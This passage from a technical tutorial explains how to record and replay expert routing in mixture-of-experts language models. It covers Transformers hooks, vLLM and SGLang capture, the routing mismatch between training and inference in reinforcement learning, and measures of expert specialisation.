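DeepSeek-V3 users can't use this method. In the log of Hugging Face's *[WIP] add deepseek-v3*, the change that added the model to Transformers, the developers remove `output_router_logits`, restore it, and remove it again. They also remove `aux_loss_alpha`, which sets the strength of the auxiliary loss. They give no reason in the log, but it's probably that DeepSeek-V3 balances its load mostly through the correction bias, so nothing in the library needed the logits once the auxiliary loss was gone.

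The router in that first version computes the logits but returns only the selected experts and the gate weights, in that order. Recording the logits therefore requires access to the router itself.

### A forward hook on the router

PyTorch lets a user attach a function, called a forward hook, to any module. The hook runs each time the module runs and receives the module, its inputs and its output. The built-in flag also uses forward hooks. According to Hugging Face, the library attaches them to a listed class of module and gathers the outputs into a tuple. Writing the hook by hand takes a few more lines of code, but lets the researcher choose what to save.

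```python
import torch
import torch.nn.functional as F

records = {}

def make_hook(layer_number):
    def hook(router, inputs, output):
        x = inputs[0].reshape(-1, router.weight.shape[-1])
        _, weights, experts = output
        records.setdefault(layer_number, []).append({
            "logits": F.linear(x, router.weight).cpu(),
            "weights": weights.cpu(),
            "experts": experts.to(torch.int16).cpu(),
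        })
    return hook

handles = [
    layer.mlp.gate.register_forward_hook(make_hook(i))
    for i, layer in enumerate(model.model.layers)
    if hasattr(layer.mlp, "gate")
]

with torch.no_grad():
    model.model(input_ids=ids, attention_mask=mask)

for handle in handles:
    handle.remove()
```

This hook takes the gate weights and selected experts from the router's output, but it recomputes the logits from the router's input so that they are always raw, whatever the router returns as its first output. The multiplication takes very little compute because a router is tiny compared with its experts. For gpt-oss, the line that recomputes the logits also has to add the constant b.

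The `hook` function returns nothing because PyTorch replaces a module's output with any value that a forward hook returns. A one-line hook that accidentally returns a value can therefore change the routing it was supposed to record. Removing the hooks at the end also matters, because running the setup twice in a notebook without removing them leaves two hooks on every router and records each token twice.

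The line that unpacks `output` has to match the model. For the first DeepSeek-V3 port, it becomes `experts, weights = output`, and recomputing the logits requires both `x` and `router.weight` in 32-bit precision, as in the model's own code. The module's name also varies. In Transformers, PhiMoE's module is named `router` instead of `gate`, so a script that looks only for `gate` would attach no hooks and record nothing.

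A hook on `experts` can instead save that module's inputs, which are the token vectors, the selected experts and the gate weights. This is the better choice when the block alters the selection after the router returns, but it doesn't record scores for the experts that weren't selected.

### A replacement router that records and replays

Hooks are good for observing routing, but some experiments need to control it, for instance by running one text with the experts chosen for another. Reinforcement learning has created demand for this because trainers want to reuse the expert choices made during generation. In the feature request *Routing Replay for MoEs*, qgallouedec noted that Transformers offered no way to override the router and suggested either a new argument or an example of how to patch a model.

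Hugging Face took the second option. According to the log of Hugging Face's *[Doc] MoE routing capture and replay recipe*, a developer first wrote recording and replay into the model files, then withdrew that code and documented a recipe that uses existing tools. The recipe is part of Hugging Face's *Monkey patching (experimental feature)*, published when version 5.6.0 was the stable release. "Monkey patching" means replacing part of a program while it runs.

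The recipe defines a new router class that inherits everything from Qwen3's router except the forward function. This version follows it with one change, in the last line:

```python
from transformers.utils.output_capturing import (
    _CAN_RECORD_REGISTRY, OutputRecorder)
from transformers.monkey_patching import register_patch_mapping
from transformers.models.qwen3_moe import modeling_qwen3_moe as qwen3

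class RecordingRouter(qwen3.Qwen3MoeTopKRouter):
    forced = None

    def forward(self, x):
        x = x.reshape(-1, self.hidden_dim)
        logits = F.linear(x, self.weight)
        scores = F.softmax(logits, dim=-1, dtype=torch.float)
        if self.forced is None:
            chosen = scores.topk(self.top_k, dim=-1).indices
        else:
            chosen = self.forced.to(scores.device).long()
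        weights = scores.gather(-1, chosen)
        if self.norm_topk_prob:
            weights = weights / weights.sum(dim=-1, keepdim=True)
        return logits, weights, chosen
```

Next, the researcher registers the replacement, loads the model and tells the library which output to save:

```python
register_patch_mapping({"Qwen3MoeTopKRouter": RecordingRouter})
model = qwen3.Qwen3MoeForCausalLM.from_pretrained(
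    "Qwen/Qwen3-30B-A3B", dtype="bfloat16").eval()

base = model.model
key = str(base.__class__)
_CAN_RECORD_REGISTRY[key] = {
    **(_CAN_RECORD_REGISTRY.get(key) or {}),
    "selected_experts": OutputRecorder(RecordingRouter, index=2),
}

with torch.no_grad():
    first = base(input_ids=ids, output_selected_experts=True)
```

`OutputRecorder` specifies a module class and an index into its output. Python indices start at zero, so index 2 is the third item, the selected experts. `first.selected_experts` holds one tensor per layer, with one row per token and eight expert numbers per row.

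Registering a replacement has to come before loading the model, because it affects only models loaded afterwards. It affects all of them until the user clears it with `clear_patch_mapping()`. Hugging Face's own example builds the model from a configuration, which demonstrates the mechanism but produces a model with random weights. An analysis needs trained weights, so the code here uses `from_pretrained`, which applies the patch automatically. The leading underscore in `_CAN_RECORD_REGISTRY` marks it as internal to the library. A later release may rename or remove it without notice, so it is wise to note the library version alongside the records.

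To replay a choice, the researcher puts the saved tensors into the routers and runs the model again:

```python
routers = [m for m in base.modules() if isinstance(m, RecordingRouter)]
assert len(routers) == len(first.selected_experts)
try:
    for router, chosen in zip(routers, first.selected_experts):
        router.forced = chosen
    with torch.no_grad():
        second = base(input_ids=ids)
finally:
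    for router in routers:
        router.forced = None
```

The `finally` block runs even if the model raises an exception. Without it, the routers would keep the forced choices and send the next text of the same length through the previous text's experts, without any error.

Replay fixes which experts run, but not how much each one counts. The router still computes the gate weights from its scores for the current hidden state. If a researcher replays the experts selected for a medical text on a legal text, the weights come from the legal text. This is necessary in training so that the router can keep learning through the gate weights while the selection stays fixed. The recipe describes this as the approach of Megatron, NVIDIA's training library. NVIDIA's *Design Document* for Megatron's replay feature describes the same two actions, record and replay, and the same need to clear the saved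 indices afterwards.

### When `router_logits` holds probabilities

The one changed line matters because Hugging Face's recipe returns router scores, not logits, under the name `router_logits`. The recipe's forward function computes the logits, applies a softmax, and assigns the result to the same name.

An easy mistake is to apply a softmax to these values again. With the earlier logits of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0, the correct scores are 0.61, 0.22, 0.14 and 0.03. A second softmax turns them into 0.35, 0.24, 0.22 and 0.20. The ranking is unchanged, so the selected experts still look right, but the scores now look nearly even when the first was actually much higher than the rest.

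The distortion is much worse with 128 experts. The inputs to the second softmax lie between 0 and 1, so no expert's result can be more than e, or about 2.72, times another's. Even if the router gives one expert all of the probability, the second softmax assigns it only 2.72/(2.72 + 127), or about 0.021. Any measure of router confidence computed from these values would make the router look as if it barely distinguishes between experts.

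The recorded values are still usable if the researcher knows they are softmax scores. The natural logarithm of a softmax score equals the logit minus a constant that is the same for all of that token's experts. Taking logarithms of 0.61 and 0.22 therefore recovers the gap of 1.0 between the first two logits. The overall level of the logits is lost, but it does not affect a softmax router's output. Storing the scores in the 16-bit float16 format loses more information, because the format rounds anything below about 0.00000003 to zero, and the logarithm of zero is undefined.

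`RecordingRouter` returns the raw logits as its first item instead. This doesn't affect the model's output because the block discards that item. Raw logits also suit the balancing loss, which in the PhiMoE code from the forum thread applies a softmax to whatever it receives. NVIDIA's Megatron documentation avoids the confusion by using separate terms for the logits, the scores, the probabilities and the map of selected experts.

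The built-in flag probably has the same problem in these versions. The Qwen3 source file configures the library to save item 0 of the router's output as `router_logits`. The recipe instructs users to keep the original router's return format, so the original most likely puts probabilities there too. In older releases, the router in Mixtral, Qwen-MoE and OLMoE was generally a plain linear layer that output only the raw logits. The same script run on the same model can therefore save different quantities as `router_logits`, depending on the library version.

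| Code | What the router returns, in order |
|---|---|
| Older Mixtral, Qwen-MoE and OLMoE code with a linear layer as router | raw logits |
| Qwen3-MoE recipe, around version 5.6.0 | softmax scores (named `router_logits`), gate weights, selected experts |
| DeepSeek-V3, first port (2025) | selected experts, gate weights |

Hugging Face describes the three-part format as typical of current families and advises users to read each router's class. Two commands print the version and the code that will actually run:

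```python
import inspect, transformers
print(transformers.__version__)
print(inspect.getsource(type(model.model.layers[-1].mlp.gate).forward))
```

You can also tell from the recorded values whether they are softmax scores, sigmoid scores or raw logits. If every value is at least zero and each row sums to one, they are softmax scores. If the values are between zero and one but the rows don't sum to one, they are probably sigmoid scores. Raw logits normally include negative numbers.

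### Matching rows to tokens and layers

The Qwen3 block merges the texts of a batch into one list of tokens before it calls the router, so the saved tensor doesn't mark where each text begins. If each text has L tokens, token t of text b is in row b·L + t, counting from zero. In a batch of two five-token texts, row 7 belongs to the third token of the second text. Reshaping the tensor to 2 × 5 separates the texts correctly, but reshaping it to 5 × 2 also runs without an error and matches most rows to the wrong token.

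Texts in a batch usually differ in length, and the tokenizer fills up the shorter ones with padding tokens. The router processes these like any other token. A batch with one text of 100 tokens and another of 20 has 200 rows, and 80 of them, or 40%, describe padding. Because every padding token has the same ID, they may concentrate on a few experts and make those experts look popular. The balancing loss in Hugging Face's *modeling_mixtral.py*, an older copy of the Mixtral code, leaves out padding when it counts tokens, but the tensor of router values still includes it. The attention mask removes it:

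```python
real = mask.reshape(-1).bool()
clean = values[0][real]
```

Some tokenizers put padding before the text, especially for generation. The first column then holds padding for the shorter texts, so anyone studying position has to count from each text's first real token.

Hooks that stay attached during generation produce a different layout. For two prompts of five tokens, a hook saves ten rows on the first call, with all five tokens of the first text before those of the second. On each later call, it saves two rows, one per text. After two such calls, the record has 14 rows, the right number for two texts of seven tokens. But joining the calls and reshaping the result to 2 × 7 puts the first two tokens of the second prompt at the end of the first text. Reshaping each call's rows to (texts, tokens) before joining the calls along the token axis keeps each text's tokens together and in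 order.

The flag returns a tuple with entries only for layers that have a router, so an entry's index can also differ from its layer number. In DeepSeek-V3, adding three to the index gives the layer number. Qwen2-MoE's `mlp_only_layers` and `decoder_sparse_step` settings can scatter dense layers through the model, and then no constant offset works. The hook code above avoids the problem because it numbers all layers before it skips the dense ones.

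### Wrong weights, rounding and skipped hooks

The forum user's output also included a warning about missing router weights, a problem more damaging to the analysis than the crash. PhiMoE's code names each layer's router weights `mlp.router.weight`, but the downloaded file stored them as `mlp.gate.weight`. The library therefore reported the first name as missing and filled those weights with random numbers. The second user correctly pointed out that this didn't cause the crash, and recommended loading the model with Microsoft's own code, whose names match the file. Without the crash, the first user would have collected logits with the right shape and plausible values from 32 random routers. A report of missing router weights at loading is therefore a reason to stop.

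Router scores saved as 32-bit numbers can still contain rounding error from a lower precision. In Hugging Face's recipe, the router computes the logits in the model's own precision, usually bfloat16, and converts them to 32 bits only for the softmax. Together AI's mixture-of-experts training code has an option to compute the logits in 32 bits, which its documentation recommends for numerical stability and for agreement with SGLang, a serving engine. Turning on such an option only for the recording would be a mistake, because the router could then choose different experts from the model under study when scores are nearly tied.

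Rounding can also prevent a second pass over generated text from exactly reproducing the routing during generation. In exact arithmetic the two would agree, since each token's computation doesn't depend on later tokens. But Hugging Face's *Experts backends* explains that the library's `grouped_mm` method for running experts switches to `batched_mm` for one-token steps on a GPU, because that is faster. The two methods may round differently, and a small difference in one layer can change a close choice between experts in a later one. This hardly affects most measures of specialisation, but a study of the exact experts used for one generated token should record routing during generation, with hooks.

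Faster code can also skip a hook. PyTorch checks for hooks when a program calls a module as a whole, as the error trace in the forum thread shows, so a hook on the router won't run if the code takes the router's weights and does the multiplication itself. Hugging Face's fastest backends combine many steps into one GPU program (`sonicmoe`, for example, merges the dispatch of tokens with the experts' computation). In Qwen3, a hook on the router should still work with these backends, because the block calls the router before it passes anything to the backend. A hook on a single expert won't work, and in current versions there is often no separate module to attach it to, since the library stores all of a layer's experts in one module.

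`torch.compile`, which translates a model into faster code, may also cause the model to skip a hook attached after compilation. Recording is safest without compilation and with the `eager` backend, Hugging Face's reference implementation. In any setup, the number of hook calls should equal the number of routed layers times the number of times the model ran. For example, one pass through Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 48 routed layers, should produce 48 calls.

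### Checking a record before using it

Recomputing the selection from the logits catches many mistakes at once. For a softmax family, with `r` as one entry saved by the hook:

```python
top = r["logits"].topk(8, dim=-1).indices.sort(dim=-1).values
saved = r["experts"].long().sort(dim=-1).values
match = (top == saved).all(dim=-1)
print(match.float().mean())
```

Both lists must be sorted because some routers return their experts in no particular order. The result should be 1 or very slightly less. For each token that fails, the eighth and ninth highest logits should be equal or almost equal. If they are far apart, rounding isn't the cause. The logits and the selection probably belong to different tokens or layers, or the router follows another rule.

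For DeepSeek-V3, the recomputation has to include the correction bias and the group selection, and match the library version. The first port set the scores of experts in rejected groups to zero, and a later version sets them to minus infinity. The results differ only when fewer than eight eligible experts have a biased score above zero. This should be rare, but the resulting mismatch is hard to explain without knowing about the change.

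This check doesn't test the gate weights. To do that, the researcher can rebuild a layer's output. A hook on the whole block saves its input `x` and its output `y`, and the experts then run again with the recorded values:

```python
block = model.model.layers[5].mlp
with torch.no_grad():
    rebuilt = block.experts(x.reshape(-1, x.shape[-1]), experts, weights)
print((rebuilt - y.reshape(rebuilt.shape)).abs().max())
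```

Here `experts` and `weights` are the recorded tensors for layer 5, moved back to the model's device, with the expert numbers converted back to 64-bit integers. In Qwen3, `y` and `rebuilt` should differ by no more than rounding error. If `y` is 2.5 times `rebuilt` for every token, the recorded weights lack a scaling factor. If the ratio varies between tokens but is the same for all numbers within a token, the recorded weights were renormalised and the model's were not, or the reverse. If rescaling each token's output can't make the two match, the block probably has a shared expert, whose output has to be subtracted from `y` before the comparison.

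Replay tests the complete record. If the saved experts go back into the routers that chose them, the final hidden states should be the same as before:

```python
a, b = first.last_hidden_state, second.last_hidden_state
print((a - b).abs().max())
```

Some GPU operations add numbers in a varying order, so even two ordinary runs can differ slightly. The difference between two runs without replay is therefore the right baseline for this test.

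A match alone doesn't show that the replay works. If the patch never took effect, the routers would select the same experts as usual and the outputs would still match. Replaying deliberately wrong choices can detect this, for example by using layer 5's recorded experts in layer 6 or by reversing the token order of the recorded choices. The output should then change clearly. If it stays the same, the replay isn't working.

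### How much space the records need

The amount of storage depends mainly on whether the researcher keeps the logits. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers with 128 experts each and selects eight. A 32-bit number takes four bytes, so the logits for one token need

48 × 128 × 4 = 24,576 bytes.

The selected experts, as 16-bit integers of two bytes each, need

48 × 8 × 2 = 768 bytes,

which is 32 times less. For ten million tokens, this is the difference between about 246 gigabytes and 7.7 gigabytes.

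| What to save | Bytes per layer | Bytes per token |
|---|---|---|
| All logits, 32-bit | 512 | 24,576 |
| All logits, 16-bit | 256 | 12,288 |
| The 16 highest logits, 32-bit, with 8-bit expert numbers | 80 | 3,840 |
| Selected experts, 64-bit | 64 | 3,072 |
| Gate weights, 32-bit | 32 | 1,536 |
| Selected experts, 16-bit | 16 | 768 |
| Selected experts, 8-bit | 8 | 384 |

PyTorch returns expert numbers as 64-bit integers, and saving them unchanged takes four times the space of 16-bit integers for no benefit. Eight bits are enough for up to 256 experts, which covers every model in the earlier comparison except DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 384.

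If the router computed its logits in bfloat16, storing them in bfloat16 halves the space and loses nothing. DeepSeek-V3's 32-bit logits would lose precision.

Keeping only the 16 highest logits is a good compromise for softmax routers. It preserves the selected experts, the next eight, and the margins between them. In Qwen3, these logits also give exactly the same gate weights as the full list. OLMoE's weights depend on all the experts, so its record needs one more number per layer, the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of all the logits.

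Tensors left on the graphics processor will fill its memory long before they would fill the disk. At 24,576 bytes per token, the logits for a million tokens take up almost 25 gigabytes, so the hook code moves each tensor to ordinary memory with `.cpu()`. A long run should also write the records to disk every few batches and then empty the list.

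## Getting expert choices from a serving engine

Very large models rarely run in plain Transformers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, which take up 1.6 terabytes even at one byte each, far more than one GPU can hold. Researchers and companies run such models in a serving engine, a program that spreads the weights over several GPUs and processes many requests together. vLLM and SGLang are two widely used open engines. They are also much faster than plain Transformers for models that fit on one GPU, which matters when recording routing for millions of generated tokens.

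Both engines can return the selected experts along with the text, mainly because reinforcement learning needs them.

### Why a Python hook misses the choice

A forward hook on the router works when Python calls the router as a separate module each time the model runs, but serving engines gain much of their speed by avoiding such calls.

Serving engines can save time by fusing kernels, the small programs that run on the GPU. A fused kernel does several steps in one launch, which avoids the delay of launching many kernels one after another. For models stored in certain 8-bit formats, vLLM can use a fused kernel from the FlashInfer library that both selects the experts and runs them. The list of selected experts never reaches Python, so a hook can't save it.

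Engines also use CUDA graphs, which let them record a sequence of GPU operations once and replay it for later batches without running the Python code again. A hook would run during the recording but not during the replays. An earlier version of vLLM's own capture of expert choices had a related problem. The recording stored a fixed reference to a piece of memory, so replays produced stale data.

Running the engine in eager mode, without these recordings, is slower. It lets some hooks work again, but it doesn't help with a fused kernel.

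### How vLLM captures the selection

The feature is off by default. In Python, a researcher turns it on when loading the model:

```python
from vllm import LLM, SamplingParams

llm = LLM(model="Qwen/Qwen3-30B-A3B",
          enable_return_routed_experts=True,
          enable_prefix_caching=False)
result = llm.generate(["Explain photosynthesis."],
                      SamplingParams(temperature=0, max_tokens=64))[0]

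prompt_experts = result.prompt_routed_experts
new_experts = result.outputs[0].routed_experts
```

The last two lines follow vLLM's *Routed Experts Replay*, the documentation for version 0.21.0, which also explains how the capture works.

The engine first reserves a buffer in GPU memory, with k entries per layer for each token in the largest allowed batch, one for each selected expert. Each mixture-of-experts layer keeps a permanent reference to its own slice of this buffer and writes the IDs of its selected experts there when the model runs. With ordinary kernels, a line of code right after the selection copies the IDs into the slice. The fused FlashInfer kernel writes them itself during routing. Because the slice stays at the same place in memory, a replayed CUDA graph also writes to the right location.

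After each pass through the model, the engine copies the buffer to CPU memory asynchronously, so the GPU starts the next pass without waiting for the copy to finish. During that pass, the engine uses the tokens' positions to sort the copied rows into a separate array for each request.

When a request finishes, vLLM splits its array where the prompt ends and returns the two parts. Some setups draft several tokens ahead and reject those that the full model wouldn't have produced, so vLLM also cuts off the rows for rejected tokens.

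For a 100-token prompt and 50 new tokens, Qwen3-30B-A3B's arrays in this format have the shapes 100 × 48 × 8 and 50 × 48 × 8. The axes are token, layer and rank, where rank is an expert's position in the list of eight. The list may be unsorted. `new_experts[9, 4]` contains the eight experts that the fifth layer selected for the tenth new token.

The arrays contain only expert numbers, not logits or gate weights. To estimate the missing values, a researcher can run the finished text through the model in Transformers, forcing it to use the recorded experts. The resulting gate weights are approximate because Transformers rounds differently from the serving engine.

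Each row covers the processing of one token, whose output determines the next token. The last row for the prompt therefore lists the experts that directly led to the first new token. As with hooks during generation, the last sampled token has no record. Submitting the whole text again as a prompt produces a row for that token, but the new record comes from a different run.

The capture costs little. vLLM reports a loss of about 2% in throughput on random data with 1,024 tokens in and 1,024 out, and no change in accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For a model with 40 layers and 22 experts selected per token, a buffer for 8,192 tokens needs

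40 × 8,192 × 22 × 2 bytes ≈ 14 MB

on each GPU.

SGLang works similarly. According to the documentation for slime, a reinforcement-learning framework built on SGLang, the operator starts the server with `--enable-return-routed-experts`, and the client includes `return_routed_experts` in each request. The server returns one array covering the prompt and the generated text, again without a row for the last token. NVIDIA's *RL Implementation Guide* lists routed-expert data as available only in compatible builds of vLLM and SGLang, and as unsupported in TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's own engine.

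### Missing rows and changed formats

vLLM 0.21.0 leaves gaps in the recorded expert choices that can distort an analysis. One gap comes from prefix caching, which saves the attention data for the start of a prompt so that later requests with the same start can reuse it. The reused tokens don't pass through the router again, and vLLM fills their rows with −1. If a thousand questions share a 500-token instruction, most of their records may begin with 500 rows of −1.

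If a script uses the expert numbers in these rows as indices into a NumPy table of counts, it will count every missing choice toward the last expert, because NumPy treats an index of −1 as the last item. In Qwen3, expert 127 would then appear to be chosen far more often than it was. The code above turns prefix caching off to avoid this.

Routing data is also missing when the engine runs short of memory and preempts a request, that is, interrupts it and recomputes its state later. Version 0.21.0 discards the routing collected so far and returns `None` for the resumed request. Dropping such requests could bias the sample, for instance toward short texts if long ones are interrupted more often. The documentation suggests leaving enough spare memory to prevent preemption.

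Later versions changed both the storage and the format. vLLM's code from September 2026 stores each token's expert choices under the same memory slot as its attention data, so a request that reuses cached attention data also recovers the routing that produced it.

| | Version 0.21.0 | Code and documentation from September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Result | separate arrays for prompt and new tokens | one array with prompt + new − 1 rows |
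| Format in a web response | nested lists | encoded NumPy array |
| Numbers in the GPU buffer | 16-bit | 32-bit |
| Cached prompt tokens | −1 | the stored expert numbers |
| Preempted requests | record lost | record survives for cached parts |
| Fused kernel without capture support | needs a compatible FlashInfer | stops with an error |

vLLM documents the encoded array as the format for its version that runs on Huawei's Ascend processors. The newer storage can take up several gigabytes of ordinary memory because it covers every slot in the attention cache.

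A script written for the older format may run on the newer one but treat prompt tokens as generated text. Comparing the number of rows with the number of tokens catches this error. For models with dense layers, such as DeepSeek-V3, it also helps to check whether the second axis counts those layers. The newer storage is initialized with zeros, and no router selects the same expert twice for one token, so a row that lists expert 0 eight times was never filled in.

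### Why reinforcement learning needs the record

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes the tokens in good answers more likely. Developers usually generate the answers with vLLM or SGLang, because those are fast, and compute the training updates in another program such as Megatron. Both programs load the same weights but assign slightly different probabilities to tokens, although the training mathematics assumes the probabilities are the same.

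The cause is rounding, which varies with the kernel, the hardware and the batch size. The effect usually stays small in a dense model, but it can be much larger in a mixture-of-experts model because a small rounding difference can make the router select a different expert.

Suppose three experts have logits of 2.00, 1.01 and 1.00 in the serving engine, and 2.00, 1.00 and 1.01 in the training program. If the router selects two experts, the serving engine runs experts 1 and 2, and the training program runs experts 1 and 3. A difference of 0.01 in two logits has changed which expert receives a gate weight of about 0.27. NVIDIA's *Router Replay* notes that "two valid router implementations can choose different experts for the same token".

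Training can then adjust experts that weren't used to generate the answer. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a fix called rollout routing replay, or R3 (a rollout is a generated answer). The serving engine saves its selected experts, and the training program uses them instead of selecting its own. As in the Transformers recipe, the gate weights still come from the current logits, so in the example, training would run experts 1 and 2 with weights of 0.73 and 0.27. *Miles v0.1* (2026), a paper on a training system with this feature, describes the expert assignments as part of the rollout data, alongside the tokens and their probabilities.

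### How often two engines disagree

Ma and colleagues measured how often SGLang and Megatron select different experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B. They had SGLang answer 2,048 mathematics problems, then passed the same text through Megatron. The selections differed in at least one expert for about 10% of token-layer pairs, and 94% of tokens had a difference in at least one of the 48 layers.

Most individual expert choices still agreed between the two engines. On average, about six of the 384 choices per token (48 × 8) differed, or 1.6%. Switching engines would barely change a count of how often each expert runs, but it would often change the result of a study that depends on the exact set of experts used for a single token.

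The differences also cluster in certain tokens. If each layer had an independent 10% chance of disagreeing, only 0.9⁴⁸, or 0.6%, of tokens would match in every layer, but 6% did. Mathematical tokens were the least stable. The digit "0" averaged 17 differing choices, and "frac", part of the command for a fraction, averaged 16.6. Ma and colleagues suggest that hidden states change more sharply during calculation, which would make routing less stable. The average number of differing experts also rose with depth, from 0.02 in the first layer to 0.21 at layer 36, then fell in the last few layers. This is roughly what one would expect if small errors accumulate through the model.

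Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, made the comparison most relevant to someone who records routing, between Transformers and vLLM. They ran Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B-Chat in both programs in bfloat16. Across 6,000 positions in generated text, the programs selected different sets of experts in an average of 3.69 of the 24 layers per position. They agreed in every layer at only 8.0% of positions. vLLM ran in eager mode with prefix caching off, so neither CUDA graphs nor cached prompts can explain the result.

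Yu and colleagues compared the log-probabilities that the programs gave to possible next tokens, and found larger differences where the routing differed more. The standard deviation of the difference was 0.240 at positions where the routing matched in every layer and 0.457 where it differed in at least seven layers. A dense model from the same family had a standard deviation of only 0.079, well below the 0.240 for matching routing, so routing differences at the current token can't be the whole cause. Differences in how the programs routed earlier tokens may also contribute, because attention carries their effects forward.

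### What replay changes

Replaying the experts removes much of the mismatch. Ma and colleagues measured the mismatch by the share of tokens whose probability differed by more than a factor of two between the programs, and by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. They tested four models, including Moonlight, which has a sigmoid router.

| Model | Tokens per million off by more than a factor of two | With replay | KL divergence × 1,000 | With replay |
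|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 254 | 5.8 | 1.37 | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, fine-tuned | 2,250 | 216 | 4.06 | 1.17 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, fine-tuned | 98 | 1.1 | 1.03 | 0.50 |
| Moonlight-16B-A3B | 17 | 0.7 | 0.37 | 0.19 |

In a separate measurement, the dense Qwen3-8B had a KL divergence of 0.64 on the same scale, so replay brings Qwen3-30B-A3B's divergence close to that of a model with no router. Some divergence remains, and *Stale but Stable* (2026) points out that the hidden states, logits and experts' weights can still differ between the two programs.

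Replay had a large effect on some training runs. When Ma and colleagues trained a fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B with GRPO, a common method, and without replay, training collapsed at step 60. The run's best average score on four mathematics benchmarks was 62.2. With replay, the run lasted all 180 planned steps and reached 71.8. Replay added 3.45% to the time per token. The pattern was the same on software tasks, where the run without replay collapsed after about 90 steps.

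These scores are the best checkpoints of single training runs, so small differences between methods mean little. Replay isn't always necessary. When training started from the base model, reweighting tokens by the ratio of the two programs' probabilities also avoided collapse, and scored 69.2 against 70.7 for replay. *Relax* (2026), a paper on another training system, reports that replay cut the mismatch in log-probabilities by about 38%, but rewards followed the same path with and without it. Different routing clearly contributes to the mismatch, but how much harm it does depends on the training setup.

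*PR2* (2026) warns that replaying old expert choices may keep training from reaching experts that the updated router would select. *Router Drift Control* (2026) analyses the resulting bias in the updates.

### A record belongs to one engine, precision and batch

Expert choices for the same text and weights can vary with the engine, numerical precision and batch, so a routing record describes only one run. Engines choose kernels partly by batch size, so a prompt can take slightly different routes when the engine processes it alone or with thirty others. On a shared server, the routes can therefore depend on other people's requests.

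Some engines offer a batch-invariant mode, which reduces these differences but can be slower or less convenient. vLLM's example script *Routed Experts E2E* switches this mode on and can run the same prompts twice to compare the routing. Even so, it accepts a mismatch of just under 5% by default. That figure isn't comparable with the 10% that Ma and colleagues found, because the script compares only the sum of each token's expert numbers and so misses a change from experts 3 and 8 to 4 and 7. It also counts every token after the first mismatch in a text as a mismatch.

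Weights can also change partway through a record. In some reinforcement-learning systems, a long answer continues after a training update, and the engine reprocesses the earlier tokens with the new weights. Those tokens then have two routing records, one from when they were generated and one from the reprocessing, which the rest of the answer depends on. Ma and colleagues show that a single training pass can't match both, and suggest training on the two parts of the answer separately or forcing the original expert choices during reprocessing.

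For an analysis with fixed weights, the main precaution is to record all the texts in the same way. If a researcher records mathematics in vLLM and fiction in Transformers, some of the apparent difference between subjects will come from the engines, which probably affect the mathematics more. The researcher should also store the engine's version, the number format, the kernel backend, the batch settings and the number of GPUs with the data.

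Recording a sample of the texts twice, in different batches, shows how much the routing varies when the text and weights stay the same. If 4% of expert selections change between the two runs, a 4% difference between two versions of a sentence is no evidence that the router responds to the wording.

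## Turning routing records into measures of specialisation

Running ten million tokens through Qwen3-30B-A3B produces 3.84 billion expert assignments. To support a claim such as "expert 12 in layer 5 prefers legal text", a researcher has to count something in these assignments and compare the count with what a router that ignored the text would produce. *MoE Routing Testbed* (Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues, 2026) notes that no measure of specialisation is yet widely accepted. Four common ones come from *OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the model of the same name: domain specialisation, vocabulary specialisation, expert co-activation and router saturation. Each formula below applies to a single layer.

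### Shares of a domain or a vocabulary entry

Domain specialisation is the share of a domain's tokens that the router sends to a particular expert:

domain specialisation(i, D) = N(i, D) / N(D)

N(D) is the number of tokens from domain D, and N(i, D) is the number of those tokens whose k selected experts include expert i. If 300 of 1,000 legal tokens go to expert 5, the ratio N(i, D)/N(D) is 30%.

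A router that picked k of E experts at random would send each expert k/E of the tokens. This chance level is 2/8, or 25%, in Mixtral and 8/64, or 12.5%, in OLMoE. Jiang and colleagues instead plotted each Mixtral expert's share of all selections, for which the chance level is 1/8, or 12.5%, because each token has two selections. Both methods are valid, but a value of 20% in Mixtral is below chance as a share of tokens and above chance as a share of selections.

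Vocabulary specialisation replaces the domain with a vocabulary entry x:

vocabulary specialisation(i, x) = N(i, x) / N(x)

Its chance level is also k/E. Muennighoff and colleagues mostly counted only the expert with the highest score, which lowers the chance level to 1/64, or 1.6%. The entry x can be the token the model has just read, the next token in the text or the token the model predicts. It's important to report which one, because they found that expert choice in later layers tracks the predicted token more closely than the input token.

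### Preference relative to the corpus

A share of 30% is unremarkable if the expert processes 30% of everything. Load balancing makes the experts' loads only roughly equal, so k/E can be the wrong baseline for a busy expert. Dividing by the corpus rate corrects for this:

preference(i, D) = P(D | i) / P(D) = P(i | D) / P(i)

If legal text makes up 5% of the corpus but 10% of the tokens that expert 5 receives, the expert's preference for legal text is 2, where 1 is the chance level. Lasy and colleagues used this ratio to compare routing across 16 sources of text. For an expert with an average load, the ratio can't exceed E/k, which is 4 in Mixtral and 16 in Qwen3. A preference of 3 is therefore close to the limit in Mixtral but moderate in Qwen3.

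Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, instead take an expert's share of all selections in one domain and subtract its average share in the other domains, so the chance level is zero.

Lists of an expert's top tokens need the same correction. *OpenMoE* (2024) lists the most frequent tokens for each expert, and line breaks, commas, "the" and single digits fill most of the lists. Those tokens are common everywhere, so they are of little use in distinguishing the experts.

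Some researchers report P(D | i), the mix of domains among an expert's tokens. *Expert Divergence Learning for MoE-based Language Models* (2026) does this in its heatmaps. The chance level for a domain is its share of the sample. Adding code to the sample raises the proportion of code among nearly every expert's tokens, even though the router hasn't changed.

Falke and colleagues reduce this mix to one number, routing purity. They take each expert's largest domain share and average over the experts:

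purity = (1/E) · Σᵢ max_D P(D | i)

The paper uses eight equally large domains, so the purity expected by chance is 1/8, or slightly more in a small sample, because the largest of several noisy shares is above their average. The paper gives the minimum as 1/E, here 1/32, but the largest of eight shares can't be below 1/8. An expert that received a single token has a purity of 100%, so purity is informative only if we also check how many tokens each expert received.

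### Mutual information

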